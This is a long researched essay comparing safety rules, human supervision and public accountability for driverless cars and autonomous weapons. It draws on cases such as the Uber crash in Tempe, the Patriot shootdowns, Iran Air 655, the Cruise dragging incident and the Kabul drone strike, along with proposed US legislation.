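Crash rules and limits on civilian casualties both allow for deaths that nobody intends. But a car with failed brakes in an unavoidable crash will hurt someone whatever it does, so its software can only choose the lesser harm. An army can usually spare the people in an apartment block by not bombing a house next door, so a casualty limit permits deaths the army could avoid, in exchange for a military advantage.

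Sometimes the military advantage of an attack is that it saves lives. If rockets from a launcher would kill 10 civilians in a town and destroying the launcher would kill 2, the choice looks much like the one in an unavoidable crash. More often the advantage is a wrecked bridge or a dead radio operator. Nobody can say how many civilian deaths a bridge is worth, and an attack on one can be proportionate even if it saves no lives.

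The German rules for cars would forbid many attacks that the law of war allows. Under those rules, a car may not sacrifice people who had no part in creating the danger, such as the family in the apartment block. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, partly because the state would have been treating innocent passengers as mere objects in order to save others. The ruling concerned peacetime emergencies, not war.

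The two rules also differ in how often they apply. A driverless fleet might go for years without meeting a true dilemma, while officers estimate civilian harm for one strike after another. If each of 1,000 strikes has an expected toll of 0.4 civilians, an officer who rounds to the nearest whole number will record zero every time, yet about 400 civilians will die. A limit on civilian deaths per attack doesn't limit the total, and autonomous weapons could greatly increase the number of attacks.

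Car makers also have to sell their cars to people the crash rule might kill, which is why Bonnefon and colleagues worried that the rule could put buyers off. An army faces no commercial pressure from the civilians its casualty limit endangers.

### Can anyone set proportionality in advance?

One answer is that governments have already set such limits. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that a limit forces commanders to discuss, before they enter a war, what level of civilian harm is acceptable. Chris Woods, who directed the monitoring group Airwars, thinks there is strong evidence that lower limits lead to less civilian harm, and that officers far from the fighting especially need such a check. Senior officials can set the limit calmly and answer for it later. A machine would then apply it exactly, without getting impatient or calling a general who always gives approval.

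The opposite answer is that no number can replace the judgment the law requires. The 1977 Protocol calls for comparing civilian harm with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", which depends on the particular attack. Suppose planners gave a junior fighter 1 point, a rocket launcher 10 and a senior commander 50, and allowed a drone to cause one expected civilian death for every 5 points. It could then cause two expected deaths to destroy any launcher. A launcher about to fire on a crowded town would score the same as one that has run out of rockets, though destroying the first matters far more.

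Gersten makes a similar objection from a commander's point of view. He thinks the limits were an attempt to turn a moral judgment into an objective number, which can't allow for the confusion and speed of war. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, adds that a limit of zero is much stricter than the law and can backfire. He thinks it lengthened the war against Islamic State, gave the group more time to commit atrocities and rewarded fighters for hiding among civilians. The same argument is made for driverless cars, that caution causes avoidable deaths, but Deptula doesn't estimate how many people the delay killed.

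A limit that is too high can also do harm, because officers may treat it as permission. Under a limit of 15, an attack that would kill 14 civilians to reach one junior fighter needs no special approval, though many lawyers would call it excessive. Applying any limit also depends on an estimate of civilian deaths. Garlasco says the Pentagon rarely compared its predictions with actual deaths, and asks how it could know whether its models were any good. The Pentagon replied that it isn't practical to measure how well one tool prevents casualties. Larry Lewis of CNA strongly disagrees and says that predicted and actual harm differ.

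The case for presetting a number is much stronger if it is used only to stop attacks, never to justify them. A commander could judge that a particular launcher is worth attacking, and the drone could break off if it detected anybody within 50 meters. The software would only have to detect people, without assessing the launcher's value, and testers can measure how reliably it detects them. However, an enemy could protect the launcher by keeping civilians beside it.

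That division of labor works only if the commander has a particular attack to judge. If the drone searches a town for hours, nobody can know before takeoff who will be near the target when the drone strikes, or how much destroying the target will matter by then.

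## Does a human supervisor make either machine safer?

An army could have someone watch the drone and stop it when it is about to attack the wrong people, instead of settling every choice before takeoff. Many carmakers rely on drivers in the same way. The supervisor has to notice and understand the mistake in time to act, which gets harder as the machine gets more reliable.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

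Sparrow and Howard think an ordinary person supervising a car that is 99.9% reliable will soon stop paying attention. Someone who lets the car drive every day also loses skill from lack of practice, and may then have to take over on an icy road. They cite estimates that a driver whose attention has wandered needs at least 2 seconds, and possibly more than 30, to understand the situation again, which is too long if a child runs out from behind a parked car.

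In a 2017 simulator experiment at the University of Southampton, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton put 26 people in a car that drove itself at 70 miles per hour and sometimes asked them to take over. They took a median of about 4.6 seconds when they had only been watching the road, and about 6 seconds when they had been reading. Individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. The car would travel about 140 meters in 4.6 seconds and 800 meters in 25.7. The drivers faced no emergency, so they might react faster to a real hazard. But the experiment timed only how long they took to resume control, and a driver can grab the wheel before understanding what is wrong.

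A car could track its driver's eyes and slow down if the driver looked away from the road, but Sparrow and Howard doubt people would want a self-driving car they had to watch all the time. They also doubt that a remote supervisor responsible for many cars would do better, since that person would know even less about what was happening around each car. Armies face the same trade-off, because one that is short of pilots gains little from autonomous drones if each drone needs a full-time supervisor.

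Improving the machine can therefore do less good than it seems. Suppose a weapon picks the wrong target in 10 of every 1,000 attacks and its supervisor stops 8 of them, leaving 2. Its developers then cut the weapon's mistakes to 2 per 1,000, but the supervisor, who now almost never sees one, catches only a fifth of them, leaving 1.6. The weapon's own mistakes have fallen by 80%, but the mistakes that get past the supervisor have fallen by only 20%. If the supervisor also causes one wrongful attack per 1,000 by overruling the weapon when it was right to hold fire, the total is 2.6, compared with 2 for the weapon alone.

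### The crash in Tempe

The death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car hit in Arizona in 2018, is an unusually well-documented failure of supervision. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, had the car's sensor data and a video of its operator. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this timeline:

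| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Had just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and ignored her earlier positions after each switch | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Placed her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognized an emergency and held back the brakes for 1 second | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
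| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Handed over control | Turned the wheel |

The car was going 39 miles per hour when it hit Herzberg. Its software never classified her as a pedestrian, because she was walking her bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk and Uber's engineers hadn't allowed for jaywalkers. They had programmed the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. They expected the operator to handle real emergencies, but the car gave her no warning when the delay began.

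The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and she looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, but her carelessness was only part of the problem. She had completed three weeks of training and 73 trips around the same route, which Uber's cars had driven about 50,000 times. The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", which gets worse as a machine fails less often. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators, but supervisors rarely checked the video, and about five months before the crash the company had stopped putting a second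 operator in each car.

The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking might have saved Herzberg, but Uber had turned it off because its radar and Uber's might interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of how Herzberg might have walked. The braking avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. When Uber resumed testing, it left Volvo's braking on, put two people in each car again and installed a camera that alerted them when the driver looked away for several seconds.

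### Cars that still need a driver

Herzberg's death involved an experimental car, but ordinary drivers now supervise similar software. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* covers two crashes in 2024 involving Ford's BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. CNN (2026) reported that in each crash, a Mustang hit stationary vehicles at highway speed, and neither the driver nor the software braked or steered away.

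The San Antonio driver was probably looking at the car's navigation system. The Philadelphia driver, whose crash killed two people, had been drinking, was probably using a phone, and was going about 27 miles per hour over the limit in a work zone. The NTSB attributed the distraction in Philadelphia to overreliance on the automation and reached a similar conclusion about San Antonio. Ford's driver-monitoring system "did not effectively mitigate" the drivers' inattention, according to findings quoted by Collision Repair Mag.

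Tesla now calls its system Full Self-Driving (Supervised) because drivers must keep watching the road and be ready to take over. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, is investigating crashes in which the system failed to alert drivers in fog and other poor visibility, and the investigation could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) adds that over the past decade NHTSA has opened 46 special investigations into crashes that may have involved Tesla's automation, more than a dozen of them fatal. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three more fatal crashes in federal records.

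The software may have been on in these crashes without causing them. A person who can correct a machine can also make it do something much worse. In June 2026, a Tesla in Katy, Texas, crashed into a house at more than 70 miles per hour and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that the car had been driving itself, but investigators found that he had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

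None of this shows that supervised cars crash more often than ordinary ones, because investigators study the crashes that happened, not the ones a driver prevented. For example, one of Uber's operators hit a parked car while avoiding an oncoming car that had entered the operator's lane. But the results from Waymo's driverless taxis show that a car can be much safer than the average driver without anyone at the wheel.

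### The Patriot shootdowns

On March 23, 2003, an American Patriot battery near the Iraqi border shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, because the plane's flight path matched the criteria for one. The plane also didn't respond to the battery's electronic identification request, probably because its transponder had failed.

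The Patriot's crew had about a minute to decide and launched a missile. British investigators later found that the computer's classification criteria were too broad and that the crew had trained to recognize threats, not false alarms. They thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane when its path changed.

On April 2 another Patriot killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, as Scharre recounts in *Army of None*. After the Tornado's loss, the Army kept its launchers on standby so that they couldn't fire until someone made them ready. A battery's screens then showed a ballistic missile that didn't exist, and an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it immediately fired two missiles and hit White's F/A-18. In Scharre's account, a step meant to give people more control led to the launch because the officer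 hadn't realized that making the launchers ready would cause them to fire.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot operators had been taught to trust the software. It also found that the system's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but this war had few enemy missiles and thousands of friendly flights. The crews had too little independent information to tell when the machine was wrong, so requiring their approval did little to protect the pilots.

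### Iran Air 655

The USS Vincennes incident shows almost the opposite problem. On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when an Iran Air passenger jet took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. About seven minutes later, the ship fired two missiles at the jet, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship's Aegis system tracked aircraft by radar and recorded their transponder signals. Its tapes contradict what crew members told the captain:

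| | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing through about 12,000 feet | Descending toward the ship |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots and rising |
| Transponder | A civilian signal | A military signal associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |

The Navy's investigators thought the military signal came from a different aircraft at Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both fighters and airliners. An operator had apparently left the identification equipment pointed at the airport as the airliner flew away. The investigators blamed the other errors largely on stress and "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the crew expected an attack and interpreted the data to fit that expectation. One officer did warn that the plane might be a commercial flight.

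Aegis had the right data and people misread it, but its design made the mistake easier to make. The large screens in front of the captain didn't show altitude, so someone had to compare readings on a small display to see whether a plane was climbing. Aegis had also changed the airliner's track number and reused the old one for a different plane, and a later analysis suggests that crew members who entered the old number may have read that plane's altitude.

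This is a good argument for removing people from such decisions. Software that checked for a steady climb and a civilian signal might have held fire, and fear wouldn't have affected it. But people on another ship also judged the aircraft correctly. David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS Sides, later wrote that he had not considered it a threat. A calmer crew on the Vincennes, or a screen that displayed "climbing" in large letters, would have been enough to prevent the mistake.

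### The chatbot and the Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military received a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the error in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Four anonymous sources told them that American forces had prepared to intercept the ship, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

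Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) relays that an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific asked an AI chatbot to analyze a ship's cargo list. Military planes were already in the air when someone discovered the mistake, and one source thought the incident "almost started a war" (quoted in Keating, *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, 2026).

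Keating calls this a textbook case of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. That fits, but the public evidence is thin and doesn't show exactly how the analyst used the chatbot, or whether anyone checked its answer against the original cargo list. Jacquelyn Schneider, a researcher at Stanford's Hoover Institution and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers failed to question their sources even before AI. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in a conclusion without seeing where the data came from.

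No autonomous weapon was involved, and a person could have refused at several stages. But by the time the warning reached the people planning the operation, it was an official intelligence report. An officer who approves an attack based on such a report may not know that it came from a chatbot's guess.

### When people said no

The ship is also an example of people stopping a mistake. Mehta (2026), in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*, reports that officials found the error shortly before the planned operation, though it isn't publicly known how they did so.

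The most famous refusal is Stanislav Petrov's. In September 1983 he was on duty at a Soviet early-warning center when its computers reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Petrov decided it was a false alarm, because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles and ground radar hadn't detected any. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had set off the satellites' sensors.

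Four years earlier, computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defense command, had shown a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training exercise into the live system. Officers checked the data coming directly from the warning sensors and found no missiles.

Petrov and the NORAD officers could check the computers' warnings against evidence from other sources. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little such evidence. Petrov also didn't fully trust the system, which was new. A supervisor who had watched it work perfectly for ten years might have believed the warning.

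We can't estimate from these cases how often supervisors prevent wrongful attacks. A mistaken attack kills people and may lead to an official inquiry, but a correct refusal may be recorded only in a log. Counting the known disasters therefore makes human supervisors look worse than they are.

### What a supervisor needs

If supervisors rarely catch mistakes, a rule for human control that only requires someone to press a button will save few lives. People can also die if waiting for the button press lets a missile through.

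Someone who favors human control can instead conclude from the same failures that the law should require conditions under which supervision works. Time is the easiest of these to calculate. According to Keating, US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. One Israeli officer said he usually spent 20 seconds on a target from Lavender. At that rate, one person could approve 1,000 targets in under six hours. At ten minutes each, the work would take 167 hours, which 21 people could complete in one eight-hour shift. A government that can afford 1,000 missiles can afford 21 people, but adding people doesn't give a supervisor more time to decide when a missile is about to hit a ship.

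Giving reviewers more time doesn't help much if they see only the machine's conclusion. They need to see the evidence and how old it is, preferably along with information the software didn't produce. After the bombing of the school in Minab, the software company Palantir changed its Maven targeting system to review the underlying intelligence again before making recommendations. This could catch outdated records, but the same system is still doing the checking.

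Reviewers also need to be able to refuse without ruining their careers. Petrov received a reprimand, which he said was for not filling in his log during the alarm. An officer who expects to be reprimanded for refusing a target, but not for approving a bad one that the software recommended, will tend to approve.

If the supervisor falls asleep, a weapon that needs human approval to attack (a human in the loop) won't fire, but one that attacks unless a human stops it (a human on the loop) will. For this reason alone, requiring approval is safer for civilians in a town, provided the supervisor doesn't approve everything out of habit. On a ship under missile attack, letting the weapon fire by default may be safer for the crew.

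An army could measure how well its supervisors catch mistakes by adding false targets to the lists they review, while making sure that nobody could act on them. Airport security software runs a similar test by inserting pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images of bags to see whether screeners notice. If reviewers rejected 45 of 50 false targets, their approval would be some evidence that a target was valid, but if they rejected only 2, the army would be relying on a check that missed almost every error.

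### Control without a hand on the controls

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, reject the usual assumption that control means having a person near the moment of action. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* argues that a person can be in the loop without being in control, for instance if the job is to press a button whenever a light comes on. It also argues that someone outside the loop can have control, as long as the system meets two conditions.

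Their "tracking" condition requires the machine to respond to the facts that matter and to the moral reasons of the people responsible for it, and to keep doing so when circumstances change. They give the example of software that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It did well on its test pictures only because most of the wolves were standing in snow, so it would have called a husky in snow a wolf. A drone that recognized enemy soldiers by the road they used would have the same flaw, even if it had never hit a civilian.

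The other condition, "tracing", requires at least one person who designs or uses the machine to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but think only the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates what the weapon can do. Nobody then has both kinds of understanding, so the weapon isn't under meaningful human control, even if the commander approves every attack.

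By this standard, a driverless car can be under human control with nobody inside. It has to follow traffic law and respond to the other people on the road, and its makers have to understand its limits and accept responsibility for it. If the cars can't cope with cyclists, engineers can also change the road, for example by giving the cars their own lanes. The Uber car in Tempe had a person at the wheel but failed the tracking condition, because it couldn't respond properly to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. A driverless Waymo may therefore be under more human control than the Uber car was.

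If the same is true of weapons, control and safety conflict much less than the argument from cars suggests. A ship's gun could meet both conditions without anyone approving each shot if it reliably distinguishes missiles from airliners and the captain understands when it fails. A law based on this account would require good design, training and limits on use, most of which also reduce mistakes.

But the conflict remains. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say a machine that fails the tracking condition isn't under meaningful human control, however efficient it is. Suppose a drone kills 3 civilians per 100 attacks where soldiers would kill 5, but can't recognize a soldier who is surrendering. By their account, it wouldn't be under meaningful human control in any battle where soldiers might surrender. A law requiring such control would forbid the drone there, and soldiers fighting in its place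 would kill 2 more civilians per 100 attacks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also leave open how reliably a machine must respond to the facts, and a stricter threshold would rule out more weapons that might save lives.

Control in their sense doesn't guarantee good behavior either. A commander who knowingly sends a weapon that can't spare civilians to gain an advantage is fully in control of it and guilty of a crime. Asaro wants a person to consider every use of force, and he would deny that good design can replace that person's decision.

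Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought in 2018 that robots couldn't respond well enough to the moral features of a messy battlefield, and that robots used there without supervision would be out of control. They allowed that better machines, used only for suitable operations, might meet their conditions. Although an army can't give its drones a separate lane through a town, as a road authority could for self-driving cars, it can limit their use to places outside towns.

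## Can outsiders check the safety record?

When a driverless taxi injures a cyclist, the best evidence of what happened is in the car's cameras and logs, which belong to the company. An army that may have bombed a farmhouse by mistake also holds most of the evidence. But the taxi company has to give some of its evidence to outsiders, while the army mostly decides for itself what to release.

### A crash on the road

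Since 2021, federal regulators have required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. Under the current version of the order, which took effect in June 2025, NHTSA must receive a report if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash and any of these things happened:

- somebody died or went to the hospital
- the crash involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
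- an airbag opened or a vehicle needed towing
- the crash caused enough property damage

FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) puts the damage threshold at $1,000 and says companies now have five days to report a death instead of one. According to a notice in the Federal Register, less severe crashes go into monthly reports, and a company with no crashes no longer has to file anything.

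The taxi company would therefore have to report the injured cyclist, but many smaller crashes are no longer in the data. The law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of a crash in which another vehicle hits a driverless car and causes less than $1,000 of damage, with nobody hurt and nothing towed. Anyone who compares total crashes before and after June 2025 could mistake this change in reporting for better driving.

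The order also doesn't require companies to report mileage, so outsiders can calculate crash rates only for companies that publish it, as Waymo does. Companies can ask NHTSA to redact parts of a report as confidential business information, including the written account of the crash. Tesla did this in 2025 for crashes involving its robotaxis in Austin, so outsiders could see that a crash had happened but couldn't read the company's explanation. According to Mondaq, NHTSA announced plans to replace the order with a permanent rule, which would be a good opportunity to require companies to report mileage.

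Other people can investigate without relying on this data. California can suspend a company's permit. The NTSB can examine a serious crash and publish the evidence, as it did after Elaine Herzberg's death, though it can only recommend changes. An injured cyclist can sue, and a court can order the company to hand over logs and emails and its engineers to answer questions under oath.

Lawsuits sometimes uncover evidence that nobody else has found. A Tesla using the Autopilot driver-assistance system killed a 22-year-old woman in Florida in 2019. Tesla said it couldn't find some of the crash data, but an expert working for her family recovered it from the car's computer. In 2025 a jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million. Most injury cases settle before trial, though, and the evidence may then stay private.

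### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her and stopped. The robotaxi's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car began pulling over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise employees met with regulators the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles says that the employees showed it video only up to the first stop, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. The department received the full video on October 13 and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24.

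Cruise said it had shown the department the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that employees had tried to play all of it, but a bad internet connection may have kept officials from seeing the end. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, although more than 100 employees already knew about it. The company also left it out of its first written report to NHTSA. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty, and in a separate criminal case it admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

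California's regulators relied on Cruise for video of the crash, which is a serious weakness in the system. They discovered what Cruise had left out because several agencies were investigating the same crash. They could act quickly because Cruise needed their permission to operate, and federal officials could prosecute Cruise for filing a false report because the reporting order required it to report the crash.

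### What a recall makes public

A recall deals with a fault across a whole fleet, even if it hasn't hurt anybody yet. Waymo announced two on November 20, 2026, one for cars that enter closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where somebody is directing traffic by hand, after cars failed to stay stopped when police signaled to them (Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026)). Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that the recalls cover all 4,488 of the company's vehicles.

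The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* gives a lower count of 3,871 vehicles and says Waymo had reportedly sent out an update for the police signals but was still working on the closed lanes. Waymo's June recall over freeway construction zones is also public, so anyone can see that the company was still struggling with much the same problem five months later.

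### A suspected mistake by a weapon

Suppose an American autonomous drone destroys a farmhouse, and the neighbors say a family was inside. The military command responsible for the attack normally makes the first assessment of their report. If the command finds it credible, it may open a fuller investigation. The neighbors can send photographs and names, but they can't make the command show them the drone's video or explain its reasons if it rejects their account.

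The command can also publish its findings late or never. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites reporting that commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the attack on the school in Minab. The public learned this from journalists while the Pentagon's investigation was still unpublished.

If the command accepts that it killed the family, their deaths should appear in an annual report that Congress requires. In the report for 2025, the Pentagon acknowledged killing 153 civilians and injuring 243, along with nine deaths and 14 injuries it hadn't previously acknowledged. Zahn argues in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (2026) that dozens of victims are missing from the count. The total also excludes everyone killed in American airstrikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific (CBS News, *U.S.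 military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026). The US government says these people were smuggling drugs for groups it is fighting, while Just Security counts them as civilians.

The annual report has the same gap as the crash data. It covers operations that harmed civilians but doesn't give the total number of attacks, so the 153 deaths could have come from 500 attacks or from 5,000. The law also doesn't require the Pentagon to identify attacks in which a machine selected the target. Even if the death count were correct, nobody could use the report to compare the harm rates of autonomous weapons and soldiers.

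Pentagon lawyers also review each new weapon before it is used, to check whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether troops can direct it at a specific military target. Countries that have joined the 1977 Protocol must do similar reviews. But a weapon can pass even if it makes more mistakes than a soldier, because the lawyers decide only whether it is legal. Governments rarely publish these reviews.

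The Pentagon's operational test office comes closer to measuring safety. It is separate from the offices that buy weapons, and it publishes an annual report, but the most sensitive results are classified. Hegseth cut the office's staff by about half in 2025, and Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

The farmhouse family's relatives would also be unlikely to get evidence through a lawsuit. US law blocks most claims against the government for harm in combat, and a manufacturer can often avoid liability if the government approved the weapon's design. Journalists can sue for documents under the Freedom of Information Act, but these suits can take years, and the government can withhold classified material.

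### How the account of the Kabul strike changed

The American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, which people chose and approved, shows how much outside reporting can add.

| Date | What became public |
|---|---|
| August 29, 2021 | Central Command announced that it had stopped an imminent Islamic State attack. It said large secondary explosions indicated that there were explosives in the car. |
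| September 1 | General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking US officer, called it a "righteous strike". |
| September 10 | *New York Times* reporters identified the driver as Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group. They found that he had probably been loading water containers and that there was no sign of a second explosion. |
| September 17 | General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, admitted that the strike was a mistake and had killed 10 civilians, including 7 children. |
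| January 2023 | The *Times* published documents it had obtained through a lawsuit. They showed that within three hours of the strike, military analysts had concluded that it had killed at least three children. |

The military was already investigating when the *Times* published its findings, so it might have admitted the mistake anyway. But it had known about the children from the first day and took 19 days to acknowledge that all the dead were civilians. The reporters also had unusually good evidence because they could visit the site, interview Ahmadi's colleagues and watch security camera footage from his office. Reporters would struggle to get such evidence about a strike on a farmhouse behind enemy lines.

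An autonomous weapon could make such an investigation harder or easier. There might be no crew to interview and no chat log in which analysts mention children. But software can record exactly what it detected and why it classified a car as a target, while a tired operator may remember less. That record helps only if it survives the attack and someone outside the chain of command can read it.

### What is left of the Pentagon's program

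The Kabul strike and reporting on other mistakes led the Pentagon to adopt a civilian-harm program in 2022, meant to improve investigations as well as prevent casualties. By September 2026, the program's staff had fallen from nearly 200 to about two dozen, according to Direct Message News' *Pentagon cut its civilian-harm unit from nearly 200 staff* (2026).

The program's rules formally remain in place, but far fewer people are left to carry them out. Turse (2026) found in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon also scrapped a database of civilian-harm records. A good database could have helped investigators find patterns across attacks, much as NHTSA's crash data does for cars. Allam notes that the Trump administration also fired inspectors general, the officials who investigate government departments from within.

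In September, a group of Western countries met at NATO headquarters to discuss protecting civilians in war. The United States had helped found the group but sent no delegation (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*). The program could still be partly restored, according to Defense One.

### Why armies keep results secret

An army has a much better reason for secrecy than a taxi company does. In early tests, the Pentagon's Maven software correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, while human analysts managed 84%. In snow, its accuracy dropped to 30%. The first two figures help the public judge whether the software is ready, but an enemy who knew the third could wait for snow to move its tanks.

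A full report on an attack can also reveal where an informant lives, how well a camera works at night, or which radio signals the army can intercept. Soldiers may be less honest about their mistakes if they expect newspapers to print their statements.

These are good reasons to withhold details, but not to withhold everything. Central Command could have admitted that it had killed children in Kabul without revealing anything about its drones. The reasons also get weaker with time. Once an enemy has captured a drone and studied its software, as Ukrainian investigators did with the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia, secrecy may mostly keep the information from the public.

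The US Air Force conducts two investigations when one of its planes crashes. A safety investigation tries to prevent another crash and keeps witnesses' statements confidential. A separate accident investigation produces a public report. The military could investigate serious mistakes by autonomous weapons the same way.

### What an army could share

Publishing only a few totals would carry the least risk. An army could announce that its autonomous weapons had carried out 3,000 engagements in a year, of which 12 wrongly hit civilians, and give the total number of civilian deaths. It wouldn't have to reveal that 10 of the 12 happened in fog. If it had so few weapons that even the totals would help an enemy, it could combine the figures for several types of weapon, though the public would then learn less about each type.

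More detail could come out later, for example once the army has replaced the software. Researchers could then check old claims, but their results might arrive after the war and reveal little about the new version. Releasing the detail later is therefore a poor substitute for having somebody check the weapon while the army is still using it.

Independent reviewers with security clearances could check an army's safety record if they had access to the classified records. They should choose which attacks to examine, because the army could select only its successes. Suppose an army has carried out 1,000 attacks and says that 10 wrongly hit civilians. The reviewers choose 100 at random and investigate them thoroughly. If the army is right, they should find about one wrongful attack. The chance of finding six or more would be less than 1 in 7,000, so finding six would be strong evidence that the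 army's records were wrong. The reviewers could publish that conclusion without describing any of the attacks.

Even with access to a drone's logs, outside investigators would need evidence from outside the army, because the logs repeat the drone's mistakes. If it mistook a civilian for a fighter, its log would record a fighter. The investigators would have to talk to witnesses and journalists, or study satellite images of places they couldn't visit. They would also need protection from being fired by officials they might embarrass.

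### What Congress has proposed for 2027

The annual defense bill could create some of these checks. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version would make the Pentagon record failures, unintended behavior and near misses by autonomous weapons and military AI in a central repository. Weapons would also have to record the data and logic they used to select targets. The operational test office would check that the weapons work against enemies who adapt, though it would need enough money and staff from Congress.

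The House version includes a reporting program for AI incidents and vulnerabilities. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, from the law firm Wiley, describes a House proposal that would also protect people who disclose problems. According to Gizmodo, a separate Senate bill from Adam Schiff would protect whistleblowers and require detailed records of how commanders selected targets.

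Records of near misses would be especially useful. But Just Security points out that most of the proposals focus on technical failures, and few specifically require reports of civilian harm. If a drone worked perfectly but destroyed the wrong house because of an old map, the strike might never be entered in the repository. The repositories also seem intended mainly for the Pentagon's own use, so outsiders would still depend on Congress or the Pentagon to release their contents.

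None of this is law yet. In July, a vote to begin debate on the Senate bill failed, 50 to 46 (LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026)). By mid-October, the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The chambers usually agree on a final text in December or January.

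Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill comes close to writing the self-driving car argument into law. It would prohibit autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment, but the defense secretary could waive the ban in extraordinary circumstances if a weapon's error rate was no higher than that of trained human operators. To check such a waiver, Congress would need error rates for both the weapon and the operators, and no public record provides either. The Senate committee adopted the prohibition without the waiver, so under its version even a very low error rate wouldn't lift the ban.
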